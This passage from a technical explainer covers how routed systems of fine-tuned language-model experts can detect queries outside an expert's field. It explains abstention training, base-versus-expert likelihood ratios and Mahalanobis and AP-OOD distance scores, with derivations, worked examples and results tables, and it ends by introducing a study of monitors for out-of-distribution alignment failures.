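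Broad training also helped in a newer experiment. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, sampled a model's answers repeatedly, measured its accuracy at each level of agreement, and trained it to state that accuracy as its confidence. The training questions covered general knowledge, mathematics and trivia. On new mathematics questions, the probability that GPT-4.1-mini gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.53 to 0.77. It rose only from 0.58 to 0.63 on legal questions, which the training data had not included as a separate benchmark, and from 0.71 to 0.75 on medical questions. ECE improved on both legal and medical questions but worsened on TruthfulQA, from 0.10 to 0.18. Also training the model to choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right raised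 the probability to 0.66 on legal questions and 0.79 on medical ones.

Those tests all move from one set of exam-style questions to another, a much smaller change than from contract law to a Slovak recipe. Models have handled larger changes badly. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models outside the conditions of their abstention training, on questions accompanied by retrieved documents. Trust-Align 7B, a model trained to answer only from such documents, correctly abstained 89.7% of the time, up from 57.0% before that training. But it attempted only 42.7% of the answerable questions, and its answer accuracy fell from 57.9% to 24.5%. It abstained more often overall but did not get better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

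Models can also learn to abstain in response to the wrong cue. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), models trained to refuse on one kind of hallucination refused only 28% of the time on another kind, whose internal representations varied more from subject to subject. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on prompts, half of which explicitly told it to answer "I don't know" when necessary. Without that instruction at test time, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. An operator who removes such an instruction from an expert's system prompt to save tokens could disable its abstention without noticing.

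*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that trained abstention generalizes poorly across domains and that further fine-tuning can erode it. A base model that abstains well may stop doing so after it is fine-tuned on law, so developers need to test the expert on out-of-domain queries after the last round of training.

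## Comparing the expert with the base model it was tuned from

When the law expert assigns a query low probability, the query may be outside its field, or it may just contain an unusual name. The base model can help separate the two cases. An unusual name is improbable under both models, whereas legal prose should be more probable under the expert, because fine-tuning raised the probability of such text. Dividing the expert's probability by the base model's cancels much of what the models share and leaves the effect of the fine-tuning.

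*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on Llama 2 and Mistral models. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who wrote *R-Tuning*.) The method needs no extra training and no examples of foreign queries, and anyone who has fine-tuned an expert normally has the base model too. It separates familiar from foreign whole texts almost perfectly in most tests, but its results on questions put to real expert models range from excellent to almost exactly backwards.

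### Why raw likelihood misleads

A simpler method would use the expert alone. A language model assigns a probability to any text, including a query it didn't write, by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in order. In logarithms, for a text $x$ of $T$ tokens,

$$\log p(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

A low log-likelihood is an unreliable reason to flag a query because it depends on the query's length. Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so each extra token tends to lower the total. Suppose the law expert assigns a probability of 0.2 to every token in a 200-token paragraph from a lease, and 0.05 to every token in a six-token question about dumplings. With natural logarithms, the paragraph scores 200 × ln 0.2 ≈ −322 and the question scores 6 × ln 0.05 ≈ −18. A system that flags low scores would therefore flag the lease paragraph before the dumpling question,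 although each token in the question is four times less probable.

Averaging over the tokens would remove most of the length effect, but plain wording would still score high whatever its topic. The same problem occurs with images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports that models trained on photographs of common objects such as dogs and trucks gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs of such objects. This became known as the likelihood paradox, and *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that it occurs particularly when the out-of-distribution data are simpler than the training data.

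Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, attributed the paradox to a mismatch between a distribution's most probable points and the points it usually produces. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable series of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet that series turns up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Nearly every series contains some tails, usually around ten, so a run of 100 heads is suspicious even though no other series is more probable. They proposed checking whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, which means a likelihood can be too high as well as too low.

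Zhang, first author on the later Llama 2 study, argued in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) that there was never a paradox, because basic probability gives no reason why $p(x)$ should be lower on foreign data. A detector also needs a second model, of what foreign data look like, to compare with the first.

### Deriving the likelihood ratio

Suppose in-distribution texts come from a distribution $p_{\text{in}}$ and foreign texts from $p_{\text{out}}$. A detector flags every text in some set $R$. Its false-alarm rate is the sum of $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ over $R$, and its catch rate is the sum of $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ over $R$. Adding a text to $R$ therefore costs $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ in false alarms and gains $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ in catches. A detector with a fixed budget of false alarms should add the texts with the highest gain per unit of cost, which means flagging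 $x$ when

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}>k.$$

This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933. To prove it, let $R$ be the set that this rule flags and $R'$ any other set, and write $\mathbf 1_R(x)$ for a function that is 1 if $x$ is in $R$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\sum_x\bigl(\mathbf 1_R(x)-\mathbf 1_{R'}(x)\bigr)\bigl(p_{\text{out}}(x)-k\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\bigr)\ \ge\ 0.$$

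For a text inside $R$, the second bracket is positive and the first is 0 or 1. For a text outside $R$, neither bracket is positive. No term is negative, so the sum isn't either. Rearranging gives

$$\text{catch}(R)-\text{catch}(R')\ \ge\ k\,\bigl(\text{false}(R)-\text{false}(R')\bigr).$$

If $R'$ raises no more false alarms than $R$, the right side is at least zero, so $R'$ can't catch more.

The lemma also implies that flagging texts with low raw likelihood is the best possible rule if $p_{\text{out}}$ is the same for every text, because the ratio then depends only on $p_{\text{in}}$. But this assumes that foreign queries are random strings of characters, so that a particular question about the Moon is no more likely than a particular string of gibberish.

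The difficulty is that a developer doesn't know $p_{\text{out}}$. *FLatS* (2023), which derives the same ratio, estimates it with the help of a public corpus such as Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues use the base model, which has already learned from a vast amount of general text, and let the expert stand in for $p_{\text{in}}$:

$$S(x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{expert}}(x)}.$$

A high value means foreign. One might object that the base model has read plenty of law too, so it isn't a model of foreign text. This does less harm than it seems. If the base model's distribution is a mixture with a share $w$ of in-distribution text, $p_{\text{base}}=w\,p_{\text{in}}+(1-w)\,p_{\text{out}}$, and the expert matches $p_{\text{in}}$ exactly, then

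$$S(x)=w+(1-w)\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

The share $w$ shifts and shrinks the scores but doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays the same. The expert's probability for a query estimates $p_{\text{in}}$ only if fine-tuning taught the expert to predict that kind of text.

The table below shows the score for three invented queries to the law expert. The base and expert columns give log-likelihoods, and $\log S$ is the base value minus the expert value.

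| Query | Tokens | Base | Expert | log S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 20 | −46 | −30 | −16 |
| Foreign | 20 | −38 | −41 | +3 |
| Foreign, short | 6 | −13 | −15 | +2 |

For the legal query, $\log S=-46-(-30)=-16$. Fine-tuning raised the log-probability by 0.8 per token, which multiplied the probability of an average token by $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2. The second query became slightly less probable after fine-tuning, so its $\log S$ is $-38-(-41)=+3$. The short foreign query would rank as the most familiar of the three by the expert's raw likelihood, because −15 is the highest number in that column, but the ratio groups it with the other foreign query.

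A cutoff of $\log S=0$ separates these examples, but a developer would have to use held-out queries to set the cutoff for a real system. Short queries are harder to judge. With the same gain of 0.8 per token, a five-token legal query would score only −4, and one odd word could cancel that score.

### Results on whole texts

Zhang and colleagues first tested far-OOD detection by fine-tuning models on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, and using other datasets as foreign text. Against SST-2, a set of short passages from film reviews, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an AUROC of 1.000 with the ratio and 0.008 with raw likelihood, meaning the film text received the higher raw likelihood in about 99% of pairs. The newsgroup posts are much longer, so raw likelihood mostly measured length. Against IMDB, a set of complete film reviews, raw likelihood reached 0.755. The ratio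 stayed at 0.995 or above for all the models and foreign datasets in the paper's main far-OOD comparison.

Those scores are weak evidence that the ratio is useful, because film reviews are easy to tell apart from newsgroup posts. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023), which introduced the setup, had already achieved near-perfect detection by measuring distances inside a pretrained model without fine-tuning it, with an AUROC of 1.000 against SST-2 and 0.990 against IMDB. This task therefore doesn't require two language models with billions of parameters.

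The near OOD tests were harder. They used short requests of the kind people make to a voice assistant, with some types of request held out as foreign. In SNIPS, for example, Zhang and colleagues held out requests about the weather and restaurant bookings. These are the AUROC values for Llama 2 (7B), next to those of a supervised method that needs the type of each training request as a label:

| Dataset | Raw likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Method with class labels |
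|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.982 |

Raw likelihood did much better here than on the newsgroup posts, probably because the requests are all short and vary less in length, but the ratio always did better still. The label-based method, a version of Mahalanobis distance, clearly beat the ratio on CLINC150, with an FPR95 of 0.092 compared with 0.384. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because CLINC150 has 150 labeled types of request, many more than the other two datasets. A law expert's fine-tuning questions usually come without such labels, so the unsupervised comparison is more relevant. Using a larger model didn't help either, as the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 0.915 on CLINC150.

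A third set of tests used spam, with models trained only on legitimate messages. On Enron emails, the ratio raised the AUROC of Llama 2 (7B) from 0.721 to 0.991. On text messages, it lowered the AUROC from 0.960 to 0.866 for the same model and from 0.957 to 0.810 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Spammers deliberately misspell words to get past filters, and the base model is a poor stand-in for such text. It also gives the misspelled text a low probability, so the ratio cancels much of the evidence that the text is foreign. Garbled or badly scanned queries could cause the same problem in a routed system.

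When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on spam and used that copy in the ratio, the AUROC on text messages rose to 1.000. An operator with a log of foreign queries could try the same, but the log would cover only the kinds of query users had already sent.

### Questions put to fine-tuned experts

The tests that matter most for routing used experts that other researchers had trained from Llama 2. MetaMath was fine-tuned on mathematics problems, and law-chat and medicine-chat were adapted to law and medicine. In-distribution questions came from MATH (competition problems) or GSM8K (school problems) for MetaMath, CaseHOLD for law-chat and PubMedQA for medicine-chat. Out-of-distribution questions came from SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and PIQA (everyday physical tasks).

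Because questions are often too short to reveal much, Zhang and colleagues let the expert answer first and then scored the answer as well. For a question $q$ and the expert's answer $a$, they defined four ratios:

$$S_q=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(q)}{p_{\text{expert}}(q)},\qquad S_a=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(a)}{p_{\text{expert}}(a)},$$

$$S_{q,a}=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(q,a)}{p_{\text{expert}}(q,a)},\qquad S_{a\mid q}=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(a\mid q)}{p_{\text{expert}}(a\mid q)}=\frac{S_{q,a}}{S_q}.$$

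$S_q$ scores the question alone, $S_a$ scores the answer alone, and $S_{q,a}$ scores the two together. $S_{a\mid q}$ scores the answer given the question. In logarithms, $S_{q,a}$ is the sum of $S_q$ and $S_{a\mid q}$.

These are the AUROC values for the 7-billion-parameter experts:

| Expert and its own questions | Foreign questions | $S_q$ | $S_a$ | $S_{q,a}$ | $S_{a\mid q}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
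| MetaMath, MATH | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.653 | 0.739 |
| MetaMath, MATH | BoolQ | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.636 | 0.751 |
| MetaMath, MATH | PIQA | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| law-chat, CaseHOLD | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.205 | 0.392 |
| law-chat, CaseHOLD | BoolQ | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.269 | 0.131 |
| law-chat, CaseHOLD | PIQA | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.854 | 0.0045 |
| medicine-chat, PubMedQA | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.902 | 0.794 | 0.897 | 0.576 |
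| medicine-chat, PubMedQA | BoolQ | 0.927 | 0.801 | 0.907 | 0.352 |
| medicine-chat, PubMedQA | PIQA | 1.000 | 0.861 | 1.000 | 0.247 |

A person could tell mathematics from reading comprehension at a glance, but the question alone gave an AUROC of 0.214, and the best variant reached only 0.739. With GSM8K as the in-distribution set, the best variant reached 0.688.

The 0.739 result has an FPR95 of 0.79, and Zhang and colleagues don't say which class they treat as positive. If 900 of 1,000 queries are mathematics and 100 are foreign, the system wouldn't be worth running in either case. If foreign queries are the positive class, catching 95 of them would also send about 712 mathematics questions to the fallback. If mathematics is the positive class, the expert would keep 855 of its own questions but also answer about 79 of the 100 foreign ones.

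No variant is best for all three experts. In the paper's 18 comparisons, counting those with the 13-billion-parameter MetaMath, $S_a$ has the highest AUROC only in the three with law-chat, although the paper describes it as consistently better than the others. Its advantage is that its AUROC never falls below 0.496, which is about chance, whereas each of the other three variants falls to about 0.2 or lower in at least one comparison. An operator with no foreign queries to test on would be safest with $S_a$. But an operator who developed the system on mathematics would probably choose $S_{a\mid q}$, which beat $S_a$ in all 12 MetaMath comparisons, and would then get almost perfectly reversed rankings for law-chat and PIQA.

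### Why the variants succeed and fail

The failure of $S_q$ with MetaMath probably has to do with the training objective. *MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used an ordinary fine-tuning loss, which scores the worked solutions but not the questions. MetaMath's probability for a question is therefore not an estimate of $p_{\text{in}}(q)$, and the derivation from the Neyman–Pearson lemma no longer applies. Any change in those probabilities was a side effect of learning to write solutions. In the newsgroup and voice-assistant tests, by contrast, the models were fine-tuned on the same kind of text that they later scored.

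This explains why there is no particular reason to expect $S_q$ to work, but not why it ranks SQuAD questions as more familiar than mathematics while getting PIQA right. Fine-tuning may have lowered the probability of question text in general, giving longer questions higher scores. A breakdown by question length would be needed to check this.

MetaMath's answers also show why $S_a$ is weak for that expert. Asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath-7B wrote that there were plants in 30 states, divided 30 by 50 to get 60%, multiplied back and gave 30 as its answer. The question was outside the expert's domain, but the answer reads like a solution to a school mathematics problem. $S_a$ could fail in the same way if the law expert gave a methotrexate dose in fluent legal prose, because it scores the answer without the question. On another out-of-domain question, MetaMath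 repeated a single sentence over and over.

The most striking result in the table is the 0.0045 for law-chat. The following explanation is an inference from the definitions, not one that Zhang and colleagues give. The expert samples its answer from its own distribution, $p_{\text{expert}}(\cdot\mid q)$. Averaged over such answers, the logarithm of $S_{a\mid q}$ is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\log S_{a\mid q}\bigr]=\sum_a p_{\text{expert}}(a\mid q)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(a\mid q)}{p_{\text{expert}}(a\mid q)}=-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{expert}}\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}\bigr).$$

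KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative, so the average score is zero or below for every question. The average is near zero when the expert answers much like its base model, and strongly negative when fine-tuning has changed the answer a lot.

$S_{a\mid q}$ therefore ranks questions by how little the expert differs from its base. It works as a detector only if the expert differs more on its own subject than elsewhere. This seems plausible for MetaMath, which learned to write solutions in a particular style. For law-chat, the AUROC of 0.0045 means that when a case-law question was paired with a PIQA question about a household task, the expert differed more from its base on the PIQA question in more than 99% of pairs.

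Answer length can strengthen the effect or produce it on its own. The divergence of a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens, so long answers accumulate more of it. Suppose an expert gives ten-token answers in its own field and diverges from the base model by 0.5 per token, while its answers to foreign questions have 100 tokens and diverge by 0.2 per token. The average scores are −5 and −20, so the foreign questions look more familiar, even though fine-tuning changed the expert's behavior more per token in its own field. In CaseHOLD, the model picks the correct legal holding from a list, which encourages short answers that copy the prompt. PIQA questions are about how to do something and may lead to longer answers. Dividing the score by the number of tokens might partly correct for length, but the published results don't include that variant.

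The choice of base model may also have contributed. The model card from AdaptLLM, the project that released law-chat, gives its starting point as LLaMA-2-Chat-7B, a version that Meta had already tuned for conversation. Zhang and colleagues describe law-chat only as a fine-tuned Llama 2 and don't specify which version they compared it with. If it was the plain one, then

$$\frac{p_{\text{plain}}}{p_{\text{law-chat}}}=\frac{p_{\text{plain}}}{p_{\text{chat}}}\times\frac{p_{\text{chat}}}{p_{\text{law-chat}}},$$

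and the first factor measures the effect of conversational tuning, which has nothing to do with law. A chatty answer about a household task could then be far from the base model for reasons that have little to do with the expert's field. An operator should compare an expert with its immediate parent, which may not be the model that its name suggests.

### Access, cost and experts tuned by reinforcement learning

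To compute any of these ratios, a system needs both models' probabilities for a text that it supplies, which many hosted models don't provide. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities*, a guide to its evaluation software, specifies a completions endpoint instead of a chat endpoint. The endpoint must support "logprobs", which returns token probabilities, and "echo", which includes the prompt's tokens in the output. Operators who run open-weight models on their own machines can get the probabilities directly, but those who rent an expert through a chat interface generally can't, and the expert's base model may not be available at all.

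The variants differ in how much computation they need. Scoring an existing text takes one pass through a model, which is much faster than writing the text token by token because the model processes all the tokens at once. For $S_q$, both models read the question, and the system can decide before the expert writes anything. The other variants need a complete answer, which the system may then discard. $S_{a\mid q}$ adds one pass through the base model, because the expert already computed its own probabilities while writing. $S_a$ adds a pass through each model, because the expert has to score its answer again without the question. All of these variants take less computation than semantic entropy, which needs several complete answers.

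Memory can be the larger burden. A 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a fully fine-tuned expert such as MetaMath-7B needs a second model of the same size in memory. An expert made with LoRA avoids this, because the system can recover the base model by switching the adapter off. But keeping the adapter separate makes the expert somewhat slower, and *Beyond fine-tuning* (Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers usually merge it into the weights at deployment for this reason.

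Separate adapters have another advantage when the law, medicine and mathematics experts all come from the same base model, because one pass through it gives the $p_{\text{base}}(q)$ used in all three ratios. Since this number is the same for each expert, it can't change which one has the lowest score, but the system can use it as a reference point for deciding that none of them is suitable. This would still depend on the experts having learned to predict questions, which MetaMath wasn't trained to do.

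Reinforcement learning makes the comparison harder to interpret. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared the next-token distributions of models trained with rewards for verifiably correct answers with those of their base models. The two were almost identical at more than 80% of token positions, and in some cases more than 98%. Supervised fine-tuning changed the distributions at many more positions. If 98% of the positions in a 200-token answer are almost unchanged, nearly all the signal has to come from about four tokens. Those tokens could still be informative if their distributions changed mainly on the expert's own subject. But reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and doesn't train the model to match a body of text, so there is even less reason to treat the expert's probabilities as representing $p_{\text{in}}$. Zhang and colleagues tested no expert of this kind, although many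 recent reasoning models are trained this way.

### Evidence from other work and the missing routing test

There is little independent evidence for the method. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) repeats its rationale, but independent replications of the question-answering results are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues report that in 2022 Jin and colleagues used the same ratio with GPT-2 as a baseline and outperformed it with their own method. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's small size and limited training data. Their rerun partly supports that explanation, since the ratio with Llama 2 (7B) scored 0.917 on CLINC150 and Jin's method scored 0.902. However, CLINC150 consists of voice-assistant requests, on which the ratio was already most dependable.

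The paper also concludes that the ratio makes it possible to build a system that answers both general and specialist questions by choosing between the two models. But no experiment in the paper or its appendix has a second model answer the questions that the ratio flags. Detection scores alone don't show that handing over these questions would improve the answers, since the plain Llama 2 may do no better than MetaMath on questions outside MetaMath's specialty. A proper test would compare the combined system's accuracy with that of each model alone, and with that of a system that hands over the same number of questions at random.

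## Measuring how far a query lies from the training data

A distance-based detector takes the thousands of numbers that an expert's layers compute as it processes a query, and measures how far they lie from the numbers that the fine-tuning queries produced. This check needs only the expert, and the system can run it before the expert generates any output. Comparing the expert with its base model requires two models, and the safest variant of that comparison also needs a finished answer.

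The check is also fast. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) timed it in *AP-OOD* on a summarization model with 32 texts of 512 tokens each. Computing the distances took about half a millisecond, compared with 28 milliseconds to read the texts and almost 35 seconds to write the output.

### From a query to a distance

The model cuts the query into $S$ tokens and looks up a vector for each. Every layer then updates these vectors using the surrounding text. After a chosen layer, often the last, the query is represented by $S$ vectors $z_1,\dots,z_S$ of $D$ numbers each. In Llama 2 (7B), $D$ is 4,096.

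Queries differ in length, so the system has to reduce each one to a single vector, a step called pooling. Mean pooling takes the average,

$$\bar z=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}z_s,$$

and last-token pooling keeps only $z_S$. In models that read from left to right, the last token is the only one whose vector can reflect the whole query.

The developer then runs the expert's $N$ fine-tuning queries through the model and computes the mean and covariance of their pooled vectors:

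$$\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar z_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\bar z_i-\mu)(\bar z_i-\mu)^{\top}.$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new query is

$$d^2(\bar z)=(\bar z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\bar z-\mu).$$

Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma$ makes a deviation count for less in directions where the training queries vary a lot. Without that factor, the formula gives the Euclidean distance.

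Suppose a layer produces only two numbers per query, and the law expert's four fine-tuning questions have the vectors (7, 5), (3, 1), (6, 2) and (4, 4). Their mean is (5, 3), and

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&1.5\\1.5&2.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.625&-0.375\\-0.375&0.625\end{pmatrix}.$$

A new question about a tenancy has the vector (8, 6), and the dumpling recipe has the vector (8, 0). They deviate from the mean by (3, 3) and (3, −3), so both are 4.24 away in a straight line. But for the tenancy question,

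$$d^2=0.625\times 9+0.625\times 9-2\times 0.375\times 9=4.5,$$

while for the recipe the last term changes sign and $d^2=18$. The training vectors spread out mainly along the diagonal on which both numbers rise together. The tenancy question lies on that diagonal and the recipe lies across it.

The average of $d^2$ over the fitted vectors is exactly $D$, so a typical training query in a 4,096-dimensional space has a distance of about 64, not 0. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) plotted 10,000 embeddings of harmless prompts in 1,024 dimensions and found that they formed roughly a hollow sphere around their mean. A query at the center would therefore be as odd as a run of 100 heads from the biased coin, even though its distance of 0 ranks it as the most familiar query possible.

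Estimating the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ also requires enough data. With $D$ or fewer training queries, $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Developers can make it invertible by adding a small constant to its diagonal, but a poor estimate of $\Sigma$ still gives poor distances.

### Relative and nearest-neighbor distance

A legal question containing several rare surnames may lie far from the fine-tuning data even though the law expert should answer it. Relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by subtracting the query's distance from a background of general text, which has its own mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$:

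$$d^2_{\text{rel}}(\bar z)=(\bar z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\bar z-\mu)-(\bar z-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(\bar z-\mu_0).$$

This applies the earlier likelihood ratio to activations instead of text. The log of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) density is $-\tfrac12 d^2$ plus a constant, so $d^2_{\text{rel}}$ is twice the log of the ratio of background density to in-distribution density, plus a constant.

Nearest-neighbor distance compares a query with stored training vectors instead of with their mean and covariance. The system measures the distance to the closest vector, to the $k$-th closest, or to the closest ten on average. This helps when the training data form separate groups. If a law expert was trained on tenancy cases and murder trials, the mean may lie in an empty region between them, and an out-of-distribution query that lands there would get a low Mahalanobis distance. The drawback is that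 the system has to store the vectors and search them for every query. At two bytes per number, 20,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers take about 164 megabytes.

Here are the scores for the two-dimensional example. The background has its mean at (7, 1) and a variance of 4 in every direction.

| Query | Vector | Euclidean distance | $d^2$ | Background $d^2$ | $d^2_{\text{rel}}$ | Nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
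| Tenancy question | (8, 6) | 4.24 | 4.5 | 6.5 | −2.0 | 1.41 |
| Legal question with rare surnames | (2, 6) | 4.24 | 18.0 | 12.5 | 5.5 | 2.83 |
| Dumpling recipe | (8, 0) | 4.24 | 18.0 | 0.5 | 17.5 | 2.83 |

Only the relative distance separates the surnames from the recipe, because the recipe is ordinary text that isn't about law. But the relative distance would also be low for a garbled foreign query that is far from both sets of data. The likelihood ratio failed on misspelled spam for the same reason.

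### From classifiers to language models

The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis published the distance in 1936, and Lee and colleagues applied it to the internal features of neural networks in 2018. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues tested it on requests to dialogue systems in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021). With a fine-tuned Transformer (the type of network behind current language models), Mahalanobis distance beat Euclidean distance by a wide margin, even with less training data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) used the distances as input features for a separate detector, which removed the need for labeled request types.

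In 2022, Ren and colleagues extended the method from classifiers to models that write text, so that a system could withhold its output on inputs it couldn't handle, which they called selective generation. In one of their examples of the problem, which Hofmann and colleagues retell, a model trained to summarize BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023), Uppaal and colleagues reported separating newsgroup posts from film reviews almost perfectly without any fine-tuning. The same year, Liu and colleagues attributed such results to the way large language models spread their embeddings evenly in all directions, whereas older models squeezed them into a narrow cone. Ganguly and colleagues, who summarize both findings, add that fine-tuning can break up the clusters a pretrained model forms for each domain, leaving gaps where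 out-of-distribution inputs go undetected.

If so, the detector should use the base model's activations instead of the expert's. This would suit a system whose experts share a base model, since one pass through it would give the vector needed to compute every expert's distance. However, in a safety benchmark described below, the activations of a fine-tuned classifier worked much better than those of its pretrained version, so developers need to test both.

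### Why far-OOD scores say little about near OOD

A detector can separate newsgroup posts from film reviews if its features reflect any one of their differences in length, layout, vocabulary and subject. Separating them is therefore almost no evidence that the detector will catch the methotrexate question.

Hofmann and colleagues provide a good illustration. They used PEGASUS, a summarization model, fine-tuned on BBC news, and compared how well several methods detected other kinds of text. These are the AUROC values for vectors from the model's input side, with the FPR95 for Mahalanobis distance:

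| Foreign text | Nearest neighbor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis FPR95 | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.543 | 0.690 | 92.2% | 0.975 |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 0.738 | 0.864 | 64.0% | 0.985 |
| Reddit posts | 0.945 | 0.986 | 2.4% | 0.999 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.2% | 0.998 |

In-distribution text is the positive class here, so a false positive is out-of-distribution text that the detector accepts. Mahalanobis distance accepted 0.2% of the chats but 92.2% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Its average AUROC of 0.884 does not show this difference.

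Their new method, AP-OOD, changes the pooling because a mean can hide an anomaly completely. For example, if familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while foreign texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1), both average to about (0, 0). In a longer query of 30 tokens, the word "methotrexate" has only one thirtieth of the weight in the mean.

AP-OOD starts by splitting the squared Mahalanobis distance into a sum over directions,

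$$d^2(\bar z)=\sum_{j=1}^{D}\bigl(w_j^{\top}\bar z-w_j^{\top}\mu\bigr)^2,$$

where the vectors $w_j$ together determine $\Sigma^{-1}$. For each direction, it then replaces the plain average with a weighted one,

$$\bar z_j=\sum_{s=1}^{S}a_{js}\,z_s,\qquad a_{js}=\frac{\exp(\beta\,z_s^{\top}w_j)}{\sum_{r=1}^{S}\exp(\beta\,z_r^{\top}w_j)}.$$

Tokens that point along $w_j$ receive more weight. The method pools the training tokens in the same way to get a reference point for each direction, and it learns the directions from in-distribution text. With $\beta=0$, all the weights are equal and the method reduces to ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

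The gain on news articles is large, but AP-OOD did use some foreign data. Hofmann and colleagues used general web text to choose $\beta$ and other settings, though not to train the detector. An operator would also need some foreign text to choose these settings.

With 10,000 web texts as the background, relative Mahalanobis distance also helped with the CNN and Daily Mail articles, with an AUROC of 0.814 compared with 0.690 for the plain distance. But a background corpus that helps in one field can reverse the ranking in another. On an English–French translation model, the relative distance flagged legal text with an AUROC of only 0.301, compared with 0.605 for the plain distance. By the formula, the ranking reverses when legal text is farther from the background than the training text is, and by more than its extra distance from the training data.

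### A language model trained on almost everything

Hofmann and colleagues also tested Pythia-160M, a small language model of the same general design as today's chat models. They used the Pile, a very large mixed corpus, as the in-distribution data. The first three columns give AUROC values. The first is for perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability.

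| Foreign text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | AP-OOD | AP-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | 0.651 | 0.353 | 0.880 | 88.3% |
| Company annual reports | 0.483 | 0.547 | 0.681 | 91.5% |
| Articles on long COVID | 0.895 | 0.755 | 0.918 | 40.3% |
| Clinical records | 0.859 | 0.757 | 0.864 | 57.4% |
| Twitter posts | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.991 | 1.5% |
| Mean | 0.776 | 0.678 | 0.867 | 55.8% |

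AP-OOD had the best average, but at the FPR95 threshold it still accepted more than half of the foreign text. The 4chan result shows most clearly why AUROC isn't enough. AP-OOD ranked a 4chan post as more foreign than a Pile text in 88% of pairs, but the cutoff had to be loose enough to include some very odd text in order to accept 95% of the Pile, and 88.3% of the 4chan posts fell below it too.

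Unfamiliar text is harder to detect against a corpus this broad than against a law expert's fine-tuning set, which should cover a narrower range of text. The test is therefore better evidence about detecting text foreign to a base model than about detecting text outside an expert's field. It also used a model with 160 million parameters, far fewer than the experts in most routed systems would have.

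Perplexity did better than Mahalanobis distance on Pythia but much worse on the summarization model's outputs, with a mean AUROC of 0.638 compared with 0.860. The two were about equal on translation outputs. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference between summarization and translation to the number of acceptable answers. A text has more good summaries than a sentence has good translations, so a summarizer spreads its probability over several wordings even when the input is familiar. If they are right, perplexity should be a better signal for an expert that gives short, constrained answers than for one that writes advice.

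### Adding distance to a safety monitor

The routing literature has few direct comparisons of these signals on current language models, but safety monitoring has a good one. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies whether OOD detectors can catch kinds of misbehavior absent from a guard model's training data. A guard model reads a conversation and estimates whether the assistant behaved unsafely.

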